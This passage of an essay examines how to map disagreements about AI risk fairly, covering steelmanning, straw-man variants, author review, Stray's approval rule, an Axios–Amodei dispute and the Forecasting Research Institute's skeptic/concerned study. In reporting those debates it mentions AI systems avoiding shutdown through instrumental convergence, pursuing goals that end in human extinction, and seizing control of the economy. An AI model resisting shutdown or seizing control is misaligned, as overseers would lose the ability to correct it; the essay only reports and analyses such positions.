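2. For that purpose, the best argument matters more than the one a person happens to hold.
3. Repairing a flawed argument is a natural way to find a better one, while learning to reproduce it with its flaws takes time and teaches little.
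4. So steelmanning should be normal, and the ITT should be a special tool.

Davis admits he couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception. He regards this as a real gap in his knowledge, but not one worth the time to fill. He doesn't want his critics to have to pass as him either, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He takes programming as his model, where people routinely improve a colleague's suggestion and then accept it without anyone taking offence.

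He does accept the ITT as a check on whether two people are talking past each other. He also calls it a "crucial remedy" for people who think they are improving an argument when they are making it worse.

#### Improving what one hasn't understood

In the comments on Davis's post, one reader asked how anyone could steelman an idea they didn't understand, and whether they had to pass the ITT first. Davis conceded the point for cases where understanding is all or nothing. He said someone who expects to do very badly on the test should say "I don't get it" and leave the argument alone. But he thinks understanding usually comes in degrees, and that a reader can follow a comment well enough to get something useful from it even if they couldn't have written it.

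Another commenter showed how partial understanding can make a steelman weaker than what the person actually believes. Suppose a person holds a position for five reasons. They leave out the first because it seems obvious, and the last two because they are too subtle for an already long post. They state the other two imperfectly, and the reader slightly misunderstands both. The reader then improves these two misunderstood arguments without knowing what made the originals strong or that three others exist.

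Unstated reasons are a serious problem for a mapmaker who works from published writing, because a reason that seems too obvious to mention could easily be the crux. Davis expects ordinary reading comprehension to be enough in most cases, but it can't recover a reason the writer left out.

#### What a mapmaker needs

Bensinger and Davis agree more than their titles suggest. Bensinger also wants people to learn about the world when they argue, and Davis would be alarmed if a debate left him no better at passing the Ideological Turing Test (ITT). They mostly disagree about how often steelmanning and the ITT are each useful, which depends on what a person is trying to do.

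Davis is right about someone deciding whether to support a pause, who should want the best argument for one even if nobody in the pause camp has thought of it. But Bensinger is right about describing a camp. Davis's first premise fails there because a crux map is supposed to explain why people disagree, so the mapmaker is studying what the camp believes. Replacing the camp's own argument with a better one would make that explanation wrong.

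A mapmaker might steelman the pause camp by arguing that even a 5% chance of catastrophe justifies a delay, because waiting does little harm. This is easier to defend than MIRI's claim that superintelligence built soon would most likely cause human extinction. But it makes the harm from waiting a crux. A reader would expect the camp to drop its position if someone showed that a pause would delay important medical advances by ten years. People who expect extinction would presumably accept that delay.

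A mapmaker can still show a steelman to the camp's members and ask whether it is what they mean, or print it separately as an argument the camp *could* use. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) liked the comparison of steelmanning to fan fiction, which fits because readers of fan fiction know that the original author didn't write it.

### How accurate quotations can mislead

Quoting a camp word for word can still misrepresent it. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish several kinds of misrepresentation, some of which involve no misquotation.

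A leading member of the pause camp might write a long essay that calls for "an international halt to the most advanced AI development". Its main reason is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and a failed attempt could kill everyone. A later paragraph might add that data centres are raising household electricity bills. A mapmaker could quote this essay accurately and still misrepresent it in any of four ways.

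The familiar kind of straw man distorts a view to make it easier to attack. In Aikin and Casey's example, one philosopher proposes changing a hiring system and another replies that abandoning it would be absurd. The mapmaker does the same by quoting the call for a halt and saying that the camp wants to ban AI, when the essay's author would let people keep using most existing AI systems.

A critic uses a **weak man** by refuting the opponent's worst real argument and treating the whole case as beaten. Aikin and Casey describe a critic who attacks the fuel savings claimed for locally grown food and ignores the other reasons for buying it. The mapmaker could quote the sentence about electricity bills as the camp's reason and note that new power stations would solve the problem. The essay's author does hold this view, and might approve the entry unless someone asked whether they would still want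 a halt if bills fell.

A **hollow man** is a view that nobody holds, usually credited to "some people". For example, a mapmaker might write that some in the pause camp want to end technological progress, and quote the call for a halt as evidence. The quotation is real, but it doesn't express that view. Members may struggle to correct the entry because each can assume that "some" refers to somebody else.

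An iron man makes the opponent's case stronger than it is. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's years in office. This claim was easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made Stahl look ill-informed.

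The mapmaker builds an iron man by quoting the pause camp's call for a halt and explaining that the camp wants governments to approve safety plans before the largest training runs. Many readers would find this more sensible than a halt, but it misdescribes the camp. It can also make the camp's critics look careless. If the map reports an opponent's objection that governments could never enforce a worldwide halt, the opponent will seem to be attacking something nobody proposed. Yeomans's participants softened their opponents' views on ObamaCare in much the same way.

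Aikin and Casey consider a straw, weak or hollow man a fallacy only when someone uses it to end a discussion too early and make the opponent look incompetent. They also see good uses for iron men, as when a teacher turns a student's vague objection into a better one. A mapmaker needs a stricter standard, because an entry that misdescribes a camp is wrong even if it offends nobody and the discussion continues.

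The same standard sometimes requires a mapmaker to report a bad argument. Aikin and Casey observe that weak arguments can have many supporters. If most of the pause camp wanted a halt because of electricity bills, an accurate entry would have to include that reason, even though a steelman would leave it out.

### Do readers reward an accurate restatement?

Dennett expected opponents to be more willing to listen after hearing their views restated fairly. Younis tested how accurate and inaccurate restatements affect people watching the argument.

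The study, published in *Argumentation*, consisted of three experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated A's arguments accurately, misrepresented them, or didn't restate them, before giving an argument for the other charity. B's own argument was the same every time, and the accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words. Each participant saw all three kinds of reply, but only one per exchange.

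The first experiment measured how trustworthy B seemed, the second how reasonable B's reply was, and the third how persuasive B was. All three used seven-point scales. The table gives the differences between average ratings.

| Rating of speaker B | Accurate minus inaccurate | No restatement minus inaccurate | Accurate minus no restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
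| Reasonableness | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.17 |

Misrepresenting A made B seem less trustworthy and much less reasonable. There were no statistically significant differences in persuasiveness or in participants' choice of charity. Younis had predicted that B would earn more trust by restating A's view accurately than by not restating it, but that difference wasn't significant. The standard error was 0.11, so a gain in trust of up to about a quarter of a point can't be ruled out.

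The accurate restatements may not have been good enough to earn much credit. In a pre-test, 81 other people rated how accurately B represented A. The accurate versions averaged 4.88, not far above the "undecided" midpoint of 4, and the inaccurate ones averaged 2.54. The experiment didn't include a steelman, and it didn't test Rapoport's rule itself because Speaker A was fictional and couldn't endorse B's restatement. B also never rebutted A's arguments, and Younis notes that earlier research found speakers gained credibility when they raised opposing arguments and refuted them.

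The penalty for misrepresentation may not carry over to crux maps. Participants had just read A's own words and could compare them with B's version, but most readers of a map have nothing to compare it with. Younis didn't measure whether individual participants noticed the distortions, but cites a 2009 experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which a straw man helped a political candidate only among readers with little personal stake in the election. A newcomer to AI strategy who has never read the pause camp's essays may find a distorted entry reasonable and trust the mapmaker no less for it.

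## What does it show when the people described approve or reject the description?

In author review, the mapmaker shows members of a camp the entry describing them. How much the mapmaker can learn from their answer depends on how much control they have over the text.

Members of a camp have the least control over their description when a mapmaker publishes first and then invites comments, as with most replies to finished maps. Only members who happen to see the map can object, and many readers will never see the objection. A mapmaker who sends members a draft beforehand can fix errors before they spread, but readers still have to trust that the mapmaker listened. Publishing the corrections removes that problem, because anyone can see which objections the mapmaker accepted. Rosenberg and colleagues did something similar by reporting participants' comments on their interpretations. Members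 have the most control over a text that both sides sign, because each side can refuse any sentence.

Researchers who study people through interviews and observation use a version of this test called member checking. They take their transcripts, themes or conclusions back to the participants and ask whether these seem right to them. In their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*, Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba considered this the most important way to make a study credible. They reasoned that a researcher who claims to have reconstructed how people see their world should be able to show those people the reconstruction and have them recognise it. Participants can also correct facts and add things they forgot to say.

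Other researchers doubt that it works so well. Janice Morse and colleagues objected in 2002 that findings combine what many participants said, so no single participant should expect to recognise themselves in the result. An entry about a whole camp has the same problem. Participants may also agree out of politeness, or object because they have changed their minds since the interview. When a participant and a researcher disagree about an interpretation, the procedure doesn't determine which is right.

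### Shah's summary of a debate

In November 2021 Rohin Shah, who had drawn the 2019 map of hypotheses with Ben Cottier, summarised a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky had argued that AI systems able to make world-changing plans will probably use those plans to pursue goals that lead to human extinction. Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, had suggested several ways out, such as getting less dangerous systems to do alignment research. Shah emailed both men a draft and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. They replied the same day, and the emails later appeared online.

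The final text is in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), so it is possible to trace what each objection changed.

| Shah's draft | Objection | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions | Gives "his argument in this dialogue" |
| Expected catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of AI plans | Yudkowsky doesn't think in those terms, and the wording ruled out other solutions | Expects catastrophe "by default" |
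| Had Yudkowsky call it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do the alignment research | Yudkowsky finds it implausible, because work that powerful is dangerous however an AI system does it | Has Yudkowsky say that AI able to make a real difference to alignment research is "almost certainly already dangerous" |
| Had Ngo propose "narrow AI systems" | Ngo meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some general ones | Uses Ngo's broader description |
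| Had Ngo suggest that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans | Ngo thinks plenty of people would use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world | Leaves the claim out |

Shah knew the field well and had the debate to work from, but his draft still misstated reasons and levels of confidence. It also made a claim about what mattered most to Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky wouldn't accept.

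The draft's mistake about confidence came from a real quotation. Shah explained that he had used the word "plausible" because Yudkowsky had called Ngo's idea one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Yudkowsky meant that the idea was plausible compared with other miracles, so leaving out "miracles" made him sound far more hopeful than he was.

Calling something a person's main argument comes close to calling it their crux. When Yudkowsky objected, Shah asked him whether refuting the argument would change his overall view a great deal, or hardly at all because it was one of several independent arguments. The same kind of counterfactual question exposed the mistake about the pause camp and 2028. Shah added that if Yudkowsky couldn't say, he would just call it Yudkowsky's argument in this particular dialogue, which is nearly what Shah published. The review therefore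 removed a claim that Yudkowsky rejected, but readers of the summary still don't learn what his crux is.

The published summary also doesn't show that Yudkowsky endorsed every sentence in it. It still says that the way developers select AI systems "does not constrain the goals" of those systems' plans. Shah had asked whether that sentence should change too, since Yudkowsky disliked similar wording in a later sentence. Someone reading only the finished text can't tell whether Yudkowsky approved the sentence or merely let it stand.

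Yudkowsky and Ngo each corrected their own part of Shah's summary. When Yudkowsky called one of Ngo's points implausible, Ngo asked whether he meant the idea or Shah's summary of it. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the idea, and that he wouldn't presume to judge for Ngo whether the summary was good.

Shah gave his own diagnosis of the disagreement in a separate passage marked as his opinion. He suggested that a major crux was whether AI that isn't dangerous can do better alignment research than people, and said his intuition about this drove part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. The same separation would suit a crux map, because a camp can veto a description of its beliefs, but a mapmaker may have good grounds for a theory about the disagreement that one side rejects.

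### A text that both sides signed

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with three of AI 2027's authors, whose scenario has AI transforming the world within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which they agreed. The essay began at a workshop in July 2025, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. According to Asterisk's note on the essay, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others. They then rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

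The essay often states a shared claim and then explains how differently the two sides understand it. For example, they agree that if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, the result would not be normal. By strong AGI they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The AI 2027 authors think this is more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require slow feedback from the real world, so if it arrived that soon, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. A mapmaker who reported only the shared claim would make the two sides look much closer than they are.

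Both sides also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the AI 2027 side agreed "only barely", with median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. The joint text kept these differences in confidence because each side could insist on its own qualification.

Sometimes the qualification is easy to miss. One heading says that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems. The text beneath it applies this only to *current* AIs, and a footnote adds that the AI 2027 signatories think it may make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that AI systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Quoting the heading as the view of all the signatories would attribute a permanent ban to people who explicitly left room for a handover.

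The signatures are strong evidence that the signatories accept the essay's statements, but weaker evidence about everyone else who agrees with AI 2027. Scott Alexander, who worked on that scenario and misjudged Narayanan and Kapoor's cruxes in his reply to them, did not sign. The essay was also a search for agreement, and two camps could sign a long list of shared beliefs without identifying the disagreement that divides them, which is what a crux map needs.

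### Choosing the text that both sides approve

Many camps are too large or too hostile to write anything together. A mapmaker can instead write several versions and survey each camp about them. Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group, proposed a rule for choosing among such versions in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He wanted chatbots to give fair answers to controversial questions, but the rule works for any text about a dispute.

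Members of each side read a text and say whether it fairly represents their view, among others. Stray stresses that this differs from asking whether it is the text they want. Someone who wants to see their opponents humiliated can still agree that a restrained text represents their own side fairly. The best text has the highest approval that all sides can reach together, which Stray calls **maximum equal approval**.

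Suppose a mapmaker tests two maps of the dispute over a pause:

| | Approval in the pause camp | Approval among its opponents | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Map B | 70% | 68% | 68% |

Map B wins. Map A pleases the pause camp more, but most opponents think it misrepresents them. The calculation gives each map the score of its least satisfied side and then picks the highest score:

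score of a map = min(approval in camp 1, approval in camp 2, …)

Averaging the camps' approval rates can favor a different map than Stray's rule does. If a third map had 95% approval in one camp and 50% in the other, its average would be 72.5%, higher than Map B's 69%, but it would lose under Stray's rule because half of one camp rejects it. Pooling everyone's answers would be even worse for a small camp. With 900 people in the pause camp and 100 opponents, Map A would have 85% approval overall and Map B about 70%, so the mapmaker would choose the map that most opponents call unfair.

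Stray also asks for the *same* percentage of each side to approve. Taken strictly, this requirement would favour a map with 60% approval on both sides over Map B, even though Map B has higher approval on each side. The lower-score calculation avoids that result and seems closer to Stray's aim of raising approval as far as possible on every side.

Stray presents the rule as a way to measure what Wikipedia's editors already try to achieve. Under their neutrality policy, they judge an article by whether all the major participants in a dispute can agree that it presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. Stray illustrates the rule with three chatbot answers about the war in Gaza and guesses which would win, but says only a survey could settle the question.

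The mapmaker also has to decide who the sides are. Stray thinks it may be practical to survey only three to five groups, chosen because many people hold their position or because it affects many people. In AI strategy, this choice could change the result. If the mapmaker puts people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence in the same camp as people who want a ten-year pause, the larger group can outvote the smaller one on what the camp believes.

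A single approval figure for a whole map also doesn't show which part people object to. Opponents of a pause might reject Map A because it misstates their reasons, or because it makes the pause camp sound too convincing. A mapmaker can distinguish these objections by asking each camp about its own entry first, then about the rest of the map.

### When members approve a wrong entry

Members of a camp can approve an entry that misdescribes them (a false approval) or reject one that is accurate (a false refusal). How much a mapmaker should learn from either answer depends on how common these errors are.

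Suppose 60 of 100 entries are accurate, and members approve 85% of the accurate entries and 40% of the inaccurate ones. They then approve 51 accurate entries and 16 inaccurate ones, so an approved entry has a 76% chance of being accurate, up from 60%. They refuse 33 entries, of which 24 are inaccurate. With these invented numbers, the mapmaker learns more from a refusal than from an approval, because members seldom refuse an accurate entry but often approve an inaccurate one.

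Flattery can lead people to approve an inaccurate description. If many members of the pause camp joined after hearing a frightening talk, but a mapmaker says they were persuaded by a careful argument about why alignment is hard, they may well approve, because they agree with the argument and like to think they reasoned their way to their position. Aiming for maximum equal approval doesn't prevent this, because a map that flatters every camp could get more approval than one that describes them all accurately.

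In *Fooling the Victim*, Katharina Stevens (2021) describes two conditions in which people can accept a distorted version of their own reasons. Stevens disputes the usual assumption in philosophical writing on straw men that the person misrepresented will notice.

Some people lack the concept they need to explain themselves. Stevens cites the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job because an eminent scientist kept groping her, before the term "sexual harassment" existed. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. Wood was ashamed and had no word for what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed. If the official had shown her a report saying that she had left for personal reasons, she might well have approved it.

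Others have forgotten how they reached their view. People often keep a conclusion and discard the reasoning, because remembering every step takes effort. In Stevens's invented example, Finn persuades his partner James to send their child to private school by giving a complicated reply to James's worries about inequality. A year later, James accuses him of rationalising his own snobbery. Finn can no longer remember his argument, so he believes James.

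The same could happen to someone who read for weeks ten years ago and decided that AI was dangerous. If opponents keep saying that the pause camp is afraid of change, this person may find the explanation convincing and approve an entry that includes it. Stevens points out that the distortion can then replace whatever the person still remembers of their own reasons, which makes it harder to correct.

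A sympathetic mapmaker can also misdescribe a view, because someone trying to make another person's argument sound reasonable tends to use reasons that seem strong from their own point of view. Stevens, drawing on the philosopher Trudy Govier, calls this "toxic charity". In another invented example, a kind friend interprets a harassed woman's story as one about awkward colleagues. The woman accepts this because she trusts that her friend is trying to understand, and author review relies on people trusting the mapmaker in the same way.

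Stevens presumes that such cases are less common than ordinary straw men, and her examples don't show how often they happen. But they suggest an easy precaution. The mapmaker can ask members to write down their reasons, and what would change their minds, before showing them the entry. If nobody mentions the crux unprompted and everyone approves it afterwards, there is some reason to doubt the approval, although members may have thought the crux too obvious to mention.

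### When members refuse an accurate one

Members may reject an accurate entry because it would embarrass them, because they expect opponents to quote it, or because they dislike a single word. Stray mentions the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that people see even careful and balanced news stories as biased when the subject is controversial enough. Stray speculates that the best possible answer about the war in Gaza might win the approval of only 20% of each side.

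False refusals can make a refusal almost worthless as evidence. If members rejected half of the 60 accurate entries in the earlier example, and still rejected 24 of the 40 inaccurate ones, only 44% of the rejected entries would be inaccurate, compared with the 40% the mapmaker would have expected without asking anyone.

A person may also reject an entry that accurately describes other members of their group. A dispute over the AI company Anthropic in November 2026 raised this problem, and also involved disagreement about what the description meant. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news outlet Axios, reported what it called a common view inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had reached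 a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Critics told Axios that this would be a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will, and the headline referred to "surrendering human free will".

The article also described the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It quoted a February interview in which he had said, about decisions where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over". It also included his remark that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and a spokesperson's statement that he had often advocated human control of AI.

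Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he thought people should surrender their free will to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has a more mixed view of automating particular tasks. He thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI do things like drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei accused Axios of blurring this distinction and pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight of AI.

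Axios stood by its reporting. A spokesperson told Newsweek that the article spoke for itself and had covered Anthropic's response at length. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic, including the one from February.

Amodei and Axios were partly arguing about different claims. Amodei plainly rejects giving up free will or letting AI govern people, but he accepts that AI should carry out some tasks on which lives depend. His quoted remark about turning over life-critical cases could refer to such tasks or to some wider authority. A reader could defend Amodei by saying that letting AI drive a car is nothing like giving up self-government, or defend Axios by answering that it wrote of "some" decision-making power, quoted Amodei and included his qualifications.

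Amodei and Axios both had reasons to stand by their accounts whether or not they were right. Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, and public opposition to AI was growing. Axios had to protect its credibility. These motives weaken Amodei's denial and Axios's defence as evidence, but they don't show that either was wrong.

Amodei could clear up much of the disagreement about his own position by answering narrower questions, such as which life-critical decisions he would give to AI and whether people could take them back. He can speak with less authority about what his employees think. Anthropic could survey them, though some might hesitate to tell their employer that they hold a view its chief executive has just called absurd.

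## Could AI-risk skeptics and the AI-concerned state each other's case?

The main structured evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, it had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk summarise one another's views and look for evidence that would change their minds. The full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, came out in March 2024.

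The study was an adversarial collaboration, a method scientists mostly use to settle disputes between theories by designing what Mellers, Yuan and colleagues call decisive tests (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Rosenberg and colleagues mention another requirement, which matters more for a crux map. Each side should show that it can characterise the other fairly before the two agree on what data would change their views.

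Opponents who try this often come away with a more complicated view instead of a new one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed past collaborators. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One respondent said that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

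### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

The institute recruited the skeptics from a forecasting tournament it had run in 2022. All 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. Two were domain experts, and the other nine were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on questions that were mostly about geopolitics and resolved within months.

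The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and looked for people who could explain their views clearly. Both groups were therefore better placed to understand an opponent than most people in either camp.

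Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics also had more help understanding the other side's case. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk.

Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. Both people had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. The calls came close to Carl Rogers's rule, since the person whose view was being summarised could object.

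In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant to name the three best arguments on either side. They sorted the answers under headings and quoted participants by alias.

### The arguments side by side

These are the arguments for a lower risk, with the headings shortened:

| Skeptics' own arguments | The concerned group's version |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Many things, some unprecedented, would have to go wrong |
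| Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The case for risk is mostly theoretical |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may be well placed to stop dangerous AI |
| There is too little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | No matching heading |
| 2100 is too soon | No matching heading |

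And these are the arguments for a higher risk:

| The concerned group's own arguments | Skeptics' version |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No matching heading |
| Base rates (how often similar things have happened) are hard to use here | Base rates are hard to use here |
| Progress is fast | Progress is fast, often faster than predicted |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
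| Alignment is hard and unsolved | Alignment is technically hard |
| Incentives may make developers incautious | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| No matching heading | Powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky |
| Stressed much less | Even unlikely dangers call for great caution if they are extreme |

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would adopt the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help achieve almost any goal.

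Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each side's summary of the other's case mostly matched what the other side would have said. They didn't score the match, but a reader who counts by their headings will find that the concerned group reproduced four of the skeptics' six themes and the skeptics reproduced five of the concerned group's six. The skeptics had done extra reading, but a difference of one theme is too small to show that it helped.

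The quotations under the headings make one of these matches look weaker. Only two concerned participants appear under the heading about many things having to go wrong. Yael wrote that extinction "looks conjunctive", meaning that several things would all have to happen. Stella wrote that the arguments for AI risk rely on long chains of reasoning without direct evidence, whereas the skeptics were mostly describing a series of events in which someone builds a superintelligence, it is misaligned or malevolent, and so on. Stella's sentence also appears under the heading about theory, where it fits better.

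The quotations also make the omissions look smaller. Zoe, a concerned participant, wrote that killing everyone "probably requires that the AI actively wants to" do it, and Yael suggested there might be no point in it. Rosenberg and colleagues put both remarks under the difficulty of killing everyone, but the remarks are partly about what an AI would want. On timing, Quentin thought the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy. A generous reader could therefore raise the concerned group's score from four to six.

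### What the skeptics left out

The one theme missing from the skeptics' summary has only one short quotation under its heading, Yael's "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". But Alex Lawsen, who took part in the study, pointed out the omission in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary.

It could be a serious omission, because the two groups' arguments about "many things" start from opposite defaults. Suppose extinction requires ten independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance:

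risk = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose survival requires six independent things to go right, each with a 95% chance:

risk = 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the groups' median forecasts at the start of the study, 0.10% and 25%. A skeptic could repeat everything the concerned group said about fast progress and the difficulty of alignment, and still treat each point as another step required for extinction. That skeptic would state the individual reasons correctly without seeing how they fit together.

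Lawsen raised the omission because the researchers had written that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. He thought the missing theme, together with the point about base rates, described the difference much better. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, offered another explanation, which was that skeptics can point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break from it needs a theory of why things will change. If so, the concerned group may use long arguments because its position requires them, and not because its members especially like theory. The researchers' short description was still open to dispute after they had spent eight weeks with the participants.

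### What the concerned group left out

Rosenberg and colleagues think two themes underlie the long-term disagreement. One is how soon AI will become more powerful than people, and how long people would then have to respond. The other is how likely advanced AI is to develop goals that give it a reason to kill everyone. These correspond to the two headings missing from the concerned group's summary, so a mapmaker who relied on it would list four reasons that skeptics really give but could miss the two most important ones.

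The concerned participants had heard both arguments, because the groups debated them on the forum. Gus, a skeptic, wrote there that a sentient AI might be benevolent, indifferent or hostile, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%. Others argued that violence has downsides even for a powerful AI, or that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values. Stella replied that even an AI with limited goals could have reasons to seek power, and that designing one without such reasons is hard.

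They may have left these arguments out of the survey because they found them weak. The survey question was about the *best* arguments that each side had put forward, which encourages people to strengthen arguments as well as describe them. Stella carefully argued that if AI progress is smooth, many AI systems with different interests might keep one another in check. The closest quote from a skeptic is Kim's single sentence that self-preserving AI systems would want to halt the development of deadly ones. Stella's argument is probably better, but it is a poor guide to how the skeptics themselves reasoned.

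The same wording may explain the skeptics' emphasis on caution. Claire wrote that since nobody knows what advanced AI could do, people should plan for the worst. This argument works even if the risk is small, so it should appeal to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, while someone who puts it at 25% hardly needs it. The skeptics may have picked the argument they found hardest to dismiss, which is a fair answer to the survey's question but overstates how much the concerned group's case relies on that argument.

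Eve, a skeptic, also stated the concerned group's case with less confidence than its members did. Pascal wrote that convergent sub-goals "are likely", and Ume wrote that they lead to catastrophic outcomes in highly intelligent, unaligned systems. Eve called instrumental convergence "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". Blake, another skeptic, came closer to an ideological Turing test by writing as an exasperated member of the concerned group. "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", Blake wrote, the skeptics had given no convincing reason to stop worrying about instrumental convergence.

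### Was misunderstanding the cause?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason the groups disagreed. The lists give this conclusion considerable support. Most themes were recognisable, and the skeptics' summary clearly shows that they had encountered the case for concern.

The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but never whether that group understood them. Someone could be satisfied with a courteous discussion even if the other person misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

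Nobody rated the summaries blind, either. The same researchers wrote the headings for both lists and then compared them, and a heading can make two answers look more alike than they are. One of the concerned group's headings includes the point that people have controlled other dangerous technologies, but neither quotation under it does. The institute could have had participants rate the summaries blind against a baseline, as Brand and colleagues did. With 11 raters on each side, that test would have detected only large differences, but large differences are what would threaten the institute's conclusion.

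The lists also combine the answers of a whole group. Each person could give only three arguments per side, so a group's list could cover six themes even if no member could have stated all six. And because the survey came at the end, nobody knows how much participants' understanding improved over the eight weeks. Any participants who already understood each other in March had little reason to change their forecasts by May.

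Rosenberg and colleagues concede that some participants may still have misunderstood one another, and that there may be a deeper level of understanding than the ability to summarise, which perhaps takes longer to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested testing whether people would do better with more background research and time together in person. The mistake about defaults would be a failure of this deeper understanding, because someone could list all of the other side's arguments and still make it.

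### Skeptics who were worried

Several people in the skeptical group objected to its name. Gus, for example, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Rosenberg and colleagues kept the labels but noted that many of the skeptics describe themselves as concerned about advanced AI.

The forecasts support the objectors. The skeptics' median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%, so an entry saying that these skeptics doubt AI will become powerful would be wrong. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy such systems widely.

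The groups also gave similar odds of something terrible happening eventually. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in average well-being. These are the median forecasts:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
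| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Much of the dispute is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450, although three skeptics said never. The name "skeptic" doesn't convey this difference in timing, and the concerned group's headings left out the argument that 2100 is too soon.

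The study's definition of existential catastrophe was a problem for the concerned side because it covered only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed under one million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year. Ryan Greenblatt, whose odds were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, replied that this captured only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from AI. He thought AI systems might well seize control while the economy boomed and many people stayed alive. The skeptics' point that killing everyone is hard doesn't address most of the danger that someone with his view expects.

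Josh Rosenberg answered that the team had consulted advisers from the concerned camp, who thought the definition covered enough. The researchers had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the groups were still far apart. The median concerned participant gave it a 32% chance, and the median skeptic 1%. So the definition may have misrepresented the views of people like Greenblatt, but it didn't create the disagreement.

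### Understanding without agreement

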